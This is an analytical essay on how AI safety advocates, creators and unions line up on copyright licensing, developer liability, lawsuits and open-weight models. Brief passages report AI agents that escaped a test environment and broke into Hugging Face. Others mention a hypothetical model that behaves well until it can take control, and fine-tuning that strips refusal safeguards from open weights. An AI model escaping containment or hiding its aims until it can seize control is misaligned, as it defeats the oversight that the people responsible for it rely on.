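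California's AB 412, which SAG-AFTRA (2025) sponsored with the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors, is a transparency bill. The June 2026 version of *Assembly Bill No. 412* (California Legislature, 2025) would give a developer 30 days after a copyright owner's request to search its datasets, including for cropped or excerpted copies, and send the owner a list of matches. An owner who got no answer could sue for $1,000 per day of delay or actual damages, whichever was greater, after giving the developer 30 days' notice to comply.

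The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told legislators that it "does not say whether or how models can be trained", according to a CalMatters transcript. The bill exempts any model whose developer licensed all the copyrighted material it was trained on for that use. That developer would not have to answer copyright owners' questions, however dangerous the model was.

AB 412 passed the Assembly 45 to 16 in 2025 and a Senate committee 12 to 0 in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. Another committee held it back in August. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) lists the state labor federation and the Writers Guild of America West among the bill's supporters, but none of the three groups that sponsored SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA and the voice actors had both endorsed SB 1047 in 2024, so in California support went mostly from performers to safety advocates.

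Some legislators back both causes. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, also sponsored a training-data transparency bill that passed the state Assembly in May 2026, according to PRIA's *Establishes the artificial intelligence training data transparency act*.

### The proposal to fund creators' lawsuits

Remmelt Ellen's *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, a 2023 funding appeal, makes a detailed case for paying for such lawsuits. Ellen, a co-founder of AI Safety Camp, a program for people entering the field, argues that court orders against scraping would limit the data companies can train on. Developers short of data would scale up their models more slowly, giving researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI, or to establish that nobody can. Courts could issue these orders under existing law, without waiting for a treaty.

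He asked for $40,000 to cover six months of his own work and listed further projects, such as preparing a European copyright case for $45,000. He had already talked to the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors, two of the groups that later sponsored AB 412. He also planned lawsuits over unsafe products and pollution.

A commenter on the appeal doubted that suing companies would cause less conflict than working with them, and thought safety advocates had gained influence by earning the labs' trust. Ellen himself warned that a badly prepared case could set a precedent that helps developers. Tony Trupia, one of the plaintiffs he hoped to fund, was suing OpenAI without a lawyer, and his case had stalled by the time Ellen wrote *Twelve lawsuits against OpenAI*.

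American creators may not need money from safety donors. The writers who sued Anthropic had lawyers who agreed to take up to 25 percent of the settlement as their fee. Law firms will fund a case themselves if it could win a lot of money. Donations would make more difference in Europe, where Ellen was looking for funders, or in cases that seek a court order instead of damages, which are the cases safety advocates should prefer anyway.

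### What American courts have made developers pay for

Creators can demand a license only if training without one is illegal. In the United States, that depends mostly on fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use. He also allowed the company to buy print books, cut them up and scan them. But he refused to excuse more than seven million copies that it had downloaded from pirate sites to build a permanent library. The state Senate committee's analysis quotes him calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing". *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), by the law firm Sher Tremonte, points out that he did not decide whether a developer may download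 a pirated copy solely for training.

Anthropic settled before trial. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, July 20, 2026) approved a $1.5 billion fund for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 a work before costs and fees. In return, the authors gave up their claims about past copying but kept the right to sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025, onward.

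A fixed penalty does little to slow a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The company had put its annualized revenue at more than $5 billion that August, so the settlement was worth roughly three and a half months of revenue. A year later Reuters reported, citing one source, that the figure had passed $65 billion. At that rate, the $1.5 billion settlement equals about eight days of revenue. Anthropic is also paying it in four installments, the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals.

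Acquiring books lawfully was also cheap. If a used book costs $20 to buy and scan, seven million would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. Authors would earn nothing from these sales because they get no royalties on used copies. Alsup's ruling makes piracy expensive but doesn't require developers to ask for consent.

Other judges have been more sympathetic to creators. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors suing it had offered no meaningful evidence that AI-written books would hurt their sales, but he added that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, and it ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had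 used editorial summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool. The court counted harm to the developing market for licensing such material as training data against ROSS, and other copyright owners will cite that reasoning. But ROSS's tool only retrieved existing passages, and Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) notes that the judges expressly said they were not addressing generative AI.

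The largest open case combines the suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The Trump administration has taken the developers' side. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) cites the president's policy of sustaining American AI dominance. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* reports that the statement asks the court to treat training by itself as highly transformative fair use. On November 4, another federal judge dismissed music publishers' claims that Anthropic had copied the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs, though the publishers may amend their complaint (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

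Two outside briefs in the New York case disagree about whether AI developers could license all the content they train on. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, supports fair use and argues that licensing content at the scale of the internet is "impossible". If so, a duty to license everything would come close to a ban on training large models, which many safety advocates would welcome. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the copyright owners, replies that "robust licensing markets" already exist, in which case developers can buy what they need and continue. Copyright owners have a strong legal reason to argue that licensing is practical, since the loss of a real market counts against fair use, but the better they prove it, the less reason safety advocates have to expect a slowdown.

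### Whether expensive data would slow frontier training

Almost no one could afford to train a large model on text licensed at the settlement price of $3,000 a book. If an average book has 100,000 words, that comes to three cents a word. The Senate committee's analysis repeats a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 10 trillion words. Licensing that many words at this rate would have cost $300 billion, compared with an estimated $63 million for the computing.

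No market would set such a price. The $3,000 settled a claim of piracy, and the court noted that it was four times the common minimum award. Most of those 10 trillion words were also worth far less than the words in a published book. OpenAI's 2024 deal with the newspaper owner News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, is a better guide to prices. OpenAI could afford many such deals. Licensing every blog and forum post would be harder, because finding millions of owners could cost more than any fee they would ask for. A consent rule would therefore slow developers much more without a collective licensing scheme than with one, although most creators would be better off with the scheme.

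Developers could also switch to training on works in the public domain or on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. In 2023 Microsoft researchers trained a small language model largely on synthetic textbook-style text. However, the model that generates the synthetic text probably learned from scraped work. Unless a consent law also covers models trained on another model's output, developers could use synthetic data to avoid having to get permission.

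Copyright also has the least effect on the abilities that safety advocates fear most. An AI that finds software flaws or automates AI research draws heavily on code, technical papers and practice on problems that a computer can grade. Many programmers have already published their code under permissive licenses. Removing every novel and song from the training data would probably make a model write worse prose, and nobody knows how much its reasoning would suffer, but it might still be very good at breaking into computers. A broad consent rule would also apply to researchers who need particular texts to train or test a safer model.

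If licensing delayed AI progress by a year or two, Ellen is right that safety researchers could use the time. But chips and training methods would keep improving while the data was unavailable, so a new court ruling or a large licensing deal could allow much of the postponed progress to happen at once. Publishers would also lift the restriction when they were offered a high enough price, whether or not the models had become safe. This seems the most serious weakness of copyright as a safety policy, and it applies even if every license is expensive.

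Lawsuits are also slow. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued ROSS in 2020 and won the appeal more than six years later, after ROSS had stopped operating.

### Which developers can afford licenses

ROSS shut down, while Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and grew, roughly as opponents of stricter copyright would predict. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) argues that licensing at the prices developers currently pay would be "prohibitively expensive for most would-be competitors" and is unlikely to protect artists' jobs or incomes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes even AB 412. Alajaji (2026), writing for the foundation, argues that the many pending lawsuits show copyright owners are not powerless. The Senate committee answers that artists can currently find out whether a model used their work only by suing, which most can't afford to do.

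A safety advocate could see both benefits and risks if licensing drove out smaller developers. Regulators can inspect three frontier companies more easily than thirty, and the three might find it easier to agree on a pause. But those companies are already the closest to superintelligence, and protecting them from competitors would leave them with more money for training and lobbying.

Licensing would also give creators a financial stake in new models. A novelist whose work a company took without asking has no reason to defend its next model, but if the company paid her an annual fee for each new version, a ban on frontier training would cost her money. Creators with good contracts might then drop out of the alliance, leaving those who object to the technology itself or whose work nobody wants to license.

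Of the three demands, consent would do the most to slow AI, but only if copyright owners have a real right to refuse and many of them refuse whatever they are offered. Compensation would mostly transfer money from developers to copyright owners. Transparency could help safety researchers if developers published their full datasets, because outsiders could then check them for dangerous biological material or for test questions that make a model look safer than it is. But AB 412 would only require developers to tell owners about their own works.

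### The British dispute

In December 2024 the British government formally proposed the opt-out rule for AI training that Newton-Rex had opposed. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, fought it through amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Her first amendments, which the Lords passed in January 2025, would have made developers with links to Britain obey British copyright law wherever they trained their models. After the House of Commons removed them, she proposed a narrower requirement that AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords backed it by 272 votes to 125 on May 12, but the Commons rejected it, and the Lords gave way in June after several more exchanges between the two houses. The resulting act requires ministers to publish reports on copyright and AI but does not require developers to disclose the works they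 use.

Kidron had good reason to worry about training abroad. Japan has allowed most AI training on copyrighted works since 2019. In its London case against Stability AI, Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. The High Court then held in November 2025 that the finished model was not an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's pictures. On that reasoning, a developer can train a model in another country and sell it to British customers. AB 412 deals with this problem by covering any model offered commercially to Californians, wherever it was trained.

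Parliament also gives a rough idea of how much support for creators overlaps with worry about superintelligence. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, asked parliamentarians to sign a statement saying that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By December 2025 just over 100 had signed, including some MPs. Even if every signatory had been a peer who voted with Kidron in May, about 170 of her 272 supporters would not have signed.

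That doesn't prove that the two causes appeal to different people. Peers had to vote for or against Kidron's amendment or stay away, but they could ignore ControlAI's request without anyone noticing. Party loyalty also affected the votes, since Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had a chance to defeat a Labour government. Des Browne, a Labour peer and former defense secretary, signed ControlAI's statement, but his party was telling its peers to oppose Kidron, so his vote would be weak evidence of his views on copyright. The signatories' speeches on the data bill would be better evidence than their votes. At most, the numbers show that fewer politicians signed a warning about superintelligence than voted for transparency for creators.

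## Developer liability as common ground

Developer liability would make AI developers pay for the harm their models do, whereas copyright can make them pay for the material they train on. Unions, creators' bodies and safety groups have all supported some version of developer liability. The AFL-CIO calls for it in its agenda, SAG-AFTRA signed a declaration that includes it, and safety groups sponsored SB 1047, which would have let the state seek damages from developers. But the three groups fear different losses, and courts compensate only some kinds of loss and only some of the people affected.

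### Who could sue a developer, and for what

Five legal terms come up repeatedly in these proposals:

- Negligence makes a defendant pay if it owed someone a duty of care, broke that duty and so caused harm.
- Strict liability makes people who carry out certain dangerous activities pay for the resulting harm however careful they were.
- Product liability makes the seller of a defective or unreasonably dangerous product pay for the injuries it causes, often without proof of carelessness.
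- Public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community.
- Punitive damages are payments on top of the victim's loss, which courts normally reserve for malicious, reckless or fraudulent conduct.

If an advertiser clones a voice actor's voice to sell mattresses, she can sue the advertiser for using her identity without consent and claim the fee she would have charged. To win against the company that built the cloning software, she must show that the company itself exploited her voice, or that state law holds toolmakers responsible. Tennessee's law does so when a tool's main purpose is unauthorized copying. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue state-law claims against Lovo, which they accused of selling clones of their voices. The developer of a general-purpose model, which can imitate voices among many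 other things, is harder to sue.

If an AI-guided robot crushes a warehouse worker's hand, workers' compensation pays for her treatment and part of her wages without proof of fault. In return, she usually can't sue her employer. She can sue the robot's manufacturer, and perhaps the developer of the model that controls it, for her other losses, including pain. She must prove that the product was defective or the developer careless, and that this caused her injury. She may also have to persuade the court that AI is a product. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) reports one scholar's view that product law is "partially applicable at best" because AI is more like a service.

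After a mass-casualty attack, survivors and the families of the dead could sue the AI developer for medical costs, lost income and bereavement. They would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this contributed to the attack, even though the attacker chose to commit the crime. Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI over its chatbot. In November 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss their amended claims, arguing that established law does not recognize them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If an AI agent attacked without human direction, there would be no human criminal to blame. Under a California law, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

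A worker whose employer replaces her with software has no evident claim against the developer. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* says strict product liability covers injury "as opposed to economic loss", and her loss is purely economic. Negligence doesn't help her either, because the developer owed her no duty to keep labor-saving software off the market. The software also wasn't defective, since it did what her employer bought it to do. Federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but that duty doesn't apply to the software's developer.

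A worker may have a claim if software discriminated against her, though discrimination is a different complaint from job loss. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

Developer liability therefore helps union members when AI injures or discriminates against them, but it doesn't address labor's largest grievance, which is losing jobs to AI that does the work well. Better drafting would not easily fix that. Courts don't make a business pay for the losses it causes by offering a cheaper way to do the work. A law that charged developers for every job their software replaced would in effect be a tax on automation, and legislators could design it better if they wrote it as one.

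### Weil's case for tort law

Safety advocates have a different difficulty, in that victims of a catastrophe might well have a valid claim, but the developer could not pay it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He wants to change tort law, the law of wrongs for which people can sue, so that developers take account of those disasters in advance.

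Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, for an expected loss of $10 billion. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than it has, so it expects to pay only 0.1 percent of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion. If a safeguard that removed the whole risk cost $2 billion, the developer would lose money by installing it, even though the safeguard would prevent expected harm worth five times its cost.

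Weil would collect the missing $9.5 billion through punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system does harm that the developer can afford to pay for but that reveals a danger of something much worse. If each release produces 0.5 near misses on average, the punitive damages for each one must be $19 billion. In general, the amount is p(H − W)/n, where p is the chance of the catastrophe, H is the harm, W is what the developer is worth, and n is the expected number of near misses. The developer in the example then expects to pay $9.5 billion for near misses and $0.5 billion for the catastrophe, so the $2 billion safeguard is well worth buying.

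Weil argues in his own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that current law falls short because it requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. He would have courts or legislatures apply strict liability, which, he explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, already covers people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. He would also make punitive damages available without proof of malice or recklessness. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk he gave, adds a third measure, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

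This plan appeals mainly because regulators don't have to know which safeguards work. The developer, which knows the most about its model, decides how to reduce the risk and pays if it decides badly. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave tort law a smaller role, mostly filling gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people.

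### Problems with charging for near misses

A court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without an actuarial record, and expert estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. With the other numbers unchanged, a 1 percent chance would raise the punitive damages to $190 billion per near miss, and a 0.01 percent chance would lower them to $1.9 billion.

Weil's plan also depends on near misses being fairly common. If a release produced an average of only 0.01 near misses, each would have to cost the developer $950 billion, nearly twice what it is worth. In this example, the plan stops working below about 0.02 near misses per release. A model that behaved well until it could succeed in taking control might produce none. The plan therefore seems better suited to misuse and careless testing, which are likely to cause smaller accidents first.

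Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making the catastrophe much less likely. Weil concedes this risk in a reply to a reader, and would apply punitive damages only if the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller harm would also make the larger one less likely. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard that condition could be to apply. OpenAI could respond to such an incident by building a stronger test environment, or by training agents that don't try to escape. Both would prevent a repeat, but the second would do more to prevent harm if the agents ever got out.

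Constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $50 million of damage, Weil's $19 billion would be 380 times the compensation. A legislature could give developers fair warning by authorizing such awards in advance, but the same limit would apply.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite an AI catastrophe, Athrappully reports. That supports Weil's premise but weakens his third measure. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws lessons from nuclear power. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, up to a legal cap. A similar system could give insurers a reason to inspect AI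 developers, but developers would again ignore any harm above the cap, which is the problem Weil wants to solve.

These objections don't defeat the case for making developers pay more than they do now. A developer that expects to pay $3 billion for a $10 billion risk has six times as much reason to be careful as one that expects to pay $0.5 billion. But the objections do make liability a poor substitute for testing before release.

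### Three bills and their supporters

SB 1047 was much milder than Weil's plan. Only California's Attorney General could have sued over a safety violation, so victims would have gained no new right to sue. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, the penalty for a first violation would have been at most $10 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, but punitive damages would have required malice, oppression or fraud, as they usually do in California.

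The federal AI LEAD Act would let victims sue for themselves. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025. It classifies AI systems as products, which would settle the question that the injured warehouse worker might face in court. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for suing a developer:

- failure to take reasonable care in the design
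- failure to give adequate instructions or warnings
- breach of an express warranty
- sale of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product

Under the bill, individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue in federal court. Companies that deploy an AI system would become liable if they substantially modified it or deliberately misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Plaintiffs would have four years to sue, even over harm that occurred before the bill became law. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, warns that allowing suits over earlier harm may be unfair to defendants. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy.

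The bill's endorsers include Encode AI, which also sponsored SB 1047; the child-safety group Fairplay; the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers; and Bria AI, an image-generator company that trains on licensed pictures. None of these is a union or a creators' body. Trial lawyers fit Bruce Yandle's description of bootleggers better than unions do, since the lawyers would earn fees from the new cases. The sponsors mostly talk about children. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley said that parents should be able to sue when AI products harm their sons and daughters, and the Social Media Victims Law Center praised the senators for protecting "vulnerable kids".

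Hawley's bill with Richard Blumenthal, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, would let people sue when AI is trained on their personal data or copyrighted works without consent. Courts could award triple damages, punitive damages and attorney's fees, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Senate Bill Would Ban Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025). The bill would also stop companies from forcing these claims into private arbitration and would leave stronger state laws in place, according to AGORA's *S2367 AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act 2025*.

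According to National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025), the bill would make the fair use defense effectively meaningless. Under such a law, the authors who settled with Anthropic could also have sued over the books that the company bought and scanned. The novelist David Baldacci testified to Hawley's subcommittee about AI training five days before the senators introduced the bill. It is unclear whether any unions, creators' organizations or safety groups formally support the bill.

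| | SB 1047 | AI LEAD Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for | Safety violations involving frontier models | Harm from defective or carelessly designed AI | Training on works or personal data without consent |
| Who can sue | California's Attorney General | Victims, states, federal government | Owners of the works or data |
| Known union and creator supporters | SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, NAVA and others | None confirmed | None confirmed |
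| Known safety supporters | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode | Encode | None confirmed |
| Pays for ordinary job loss | No | No | No |

Only SB 1047 clearly had the support of all three groups, although it offered union members and creators the least. The AI LEAD Act would help an injured worker directly, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would help creators more than any right to sue over catastrophes would. Neither federal bill had become law by November 2026, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

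### The suit to freeze frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence in San Francisco Superior Court. They want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its best current model. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. In September, the Alliance for Secure AI had asked Sanders and Casar for a more measured approach than their ban on superintelligence.

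The complaint uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge a business practice because it violates another law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. None of the five concerns layoffs or the use of creative work.

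Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. A union that had spent staff time on AI could have tried the same argument, so the law probably did not prevent unions from joining. No union or creators' body joined, although Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, mentioned teachers and workers when he announced the case.

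The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance through both past incidents and future danger. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to products. In 2017 a California appeals court held former manufacturers of lead paint liable for promoting it despite knowing it was dangerous, while in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to opioid sales. The lead paint was already in people's houses, whereas the AI plaintiffs can point to break-ins but most want to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened.

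Much of their evidence comes from the companies' executives. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". An executive's estimate shows that the company knew of a possible danger, but not that the estimate is right. Altman's remark is even weaker evidence. In Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident who quoted the remark in his own suit against OpenAI admitted that Altman was "probably joking". OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president, and the defendants in San Francisco may well argue the same.

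The proposed order would also be difficult to apply. The judge would need a way to decide which of two models is "more capable" when one is better at biology and the other at writing code. Because the limit would differ for each company, a weaker developer could not build a model as capable as one its rival already sells. Developers outside the case, including those in China, could continue building more capable models.

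None of the defendants had filed a response by November 13, and no court appears to have ruled on the request by early December. States have brought similar cases with firmer evidence of harm. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, also for public nuisance and unfair competition. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that his office counts the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. As a public prosecutor, Bonta doesn't have to show that his office lost money.

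Florida and eight other states are using lawsuits over harm to children to seek limits on AI development. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing ChatGPT of harming young users, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. The eight other states sued on October 14 over similar harms. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they want penalties and an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that it is aligned with human values. These suits connect present harms to limits on frontier development more directly than anything unions or creators have filed. Plaintiffs in a separate suit object to the opposite, accusing four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

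### Liability shields and SB 813

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they take certain safety measures. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, the critic of the superintelligence statement, proposes that government-approved private bodies certify developers who volunteer, in exchange for protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish specified information about their models. Such a bargain can improve safety if certification is strict and few developers would volunteer without the protection, but if certification is weak, developers are still protected and victims bear the losses.

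California's SB 813 began as a bargain of this kind. State senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version would have let private organizations certify AI models and given certified developers what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". A developer could have used its certificate as an affirmative defense, which can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff proves her case. The defense covered claims for personal injury and property damage, according to an early digest on LegiPlex. It would therefore have applied to claims by the injured warehouse worker and the victims of a mass-casualty attack, but probably not to the voice actor's.

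The law that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, appears to contain no such protection. McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework in which independent organizations assess AI systems under rules on expertise and conflicts of interest, and working groups help identify safety standards. The office's list of what the law does includes no defense against lawsuits. A developer could still show a jury a favorable assessment as evidence that it took reasonable care, but the jury would not have to accept it.

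The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's sponsor. It is less clear who got the shield removed. The AFL-CIO and the signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration had good reason to oppose the shield, since they want developers to be liable, but that doesn't show they lobbied against it.

Federal preemption could give developers much broader protection from liability. Most tort cases are heard in state courts under state law, so a federal law that overrode state rules on AI might also block victims' claims, depending on its wording. If it did, a worker injured by a robot would have as much reason to object as a safety advocate defending SB 53.

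## Disagreement over open-weight models

A court can order a company to change or switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers. If the company has published the weights, people who downloaded them can keep using the model despite the order. Safety advocates and performers both have reason to dislike this. But some artists want models they can run themselves, and some people who worry about superintelligence see open models as protection against a few powerful companies. Developers of both open and closed models may have trained on other people's work with or without permission, so an illustrator and a safety advocate may object to different models.

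### What developers give up when they release weights

Customers of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers. The developer can therefore log requests, ban a user, fix a flaw for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that developers lose these abilities once they release a model's weights.

Releasing a model's weights also lets users remove the developer's safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model on examples in which it complies. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), others have undone their work with fewer than 100 examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that even fine-tuning on common, harmless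 datasets has weakened safeguards, so users can do this by accident.

Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training has held up better. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with text about biological threats. Their models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, though they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

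Safety advocates worry more as open models become more capable. GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The provider of a closed model could block a criminal's account if it noticed them doing this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. And if researchers discovered after release that a model tried to escape human control, nobody could shut down every copy.

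Performers have to worry about much weaker models, since copying a voice doesn't require an unusually capable one. In January 2024, someone used ElevenLabs software to fake President Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters, and the company suspended the account. In October 2025, OpenAI tightened the limits on voices and likenesses in its video app Sora 2 after the actor Bryan Cranston complained through SAG-AFTRA about copies of himself.

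Neither remedy works once people have a copy of the model. In May 2025, Civitai, a site where users share image models, banned models that imitate real people. Users had kept copies, and in July the news site 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face.

### Four combinations of training data and access

A developer may or may not have had permission to train on its data and, independently of that, may or may not be able to control the finished model, so there are four possible cases.

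| | Licensed or public-domain data | Data scraped without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Comma v0.1: few objections about consent; cannot be contained | Stable Diffusion: no consent; cannot be contained |
| Closed | Adobe Firefly: some consent; developer controls access | Midjourney: no consent; developer controls access |

In June 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released Comma v0.1, a model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It performs about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size. The consent is imperfect, because a writer who chose an open license in 2010 was probably not thinking of AI, and many such licenses require credit, which a chatbot rarely gives. Still, novelists have little reason to complain. Safety advocates have no practical reason to object either, because the model is so weak. They would object to an open-weight frontier model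 trained on the same principle, since its developer could not recall it after release.

Voice actors have more to fear than novelists from an open-weight model trained on licensed work. If a company trains a speech model only on people who agreed and were paid, and then publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune it on recordings of an actor who never agreed. The company cannot stop users from making replicas of the actor's voice. Creators may therefore disagree about such a model, depending on whether they care more about its training data or its outputs.

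Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, is the worst case for both groups. Its developers trained it on pictures collected from the web without permission, then published the weights. Artists who won a lawsuit over it could collect damages, but copies of the model would remain on other people's computers.

Adobe trained Firefly, its closed image generator, largely on its own stock library and public-domain works. Some photographers complained that when they uploaded their pictures, they had not expected Adobe to train AI on them. Otherwise, combining closed access with this kind of training data gives safety advocates and creative workers most of what they want. But closed access doesn't make a model safe. For example, OpenAI had not released the weights of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

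Midjourney's founder admitted in 2022 that the company had not sought artists' consent. This matters far more to an illustrator than to someone worried about extinction. Still, Midjourney is better for the illustrator than the open-weight Stable Diffusion in one respect, because a court can order Midjourney to block her name or retrain the model, and the change would reach every user.

Safety advocates and creators can agree to oppose open-weight models trained on scraped work. But between two frontier models, a safety advocate would prefer a closed one trained on scraped work, while most novelists would prefer an open one trained on licensed work. AB 412, the California transparency bill, would exempt a fully licensed model even if its weights were public, whereas SB 1047's requirements did not depend on where the training data came from.

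### Arguments for open weights

The political argument for open weights is that closed AI puts too much power in the hands of a few companies. In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg objected to the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power", according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. The argument gets stronger if AI also takes over work that gives ordinary people leverage. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has argued that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopia. Both men work for companies with a commercial interest in the debate. Meta does not fully follow Zuckerberg's principle, since it keeps its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, partly for security reasons,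 according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

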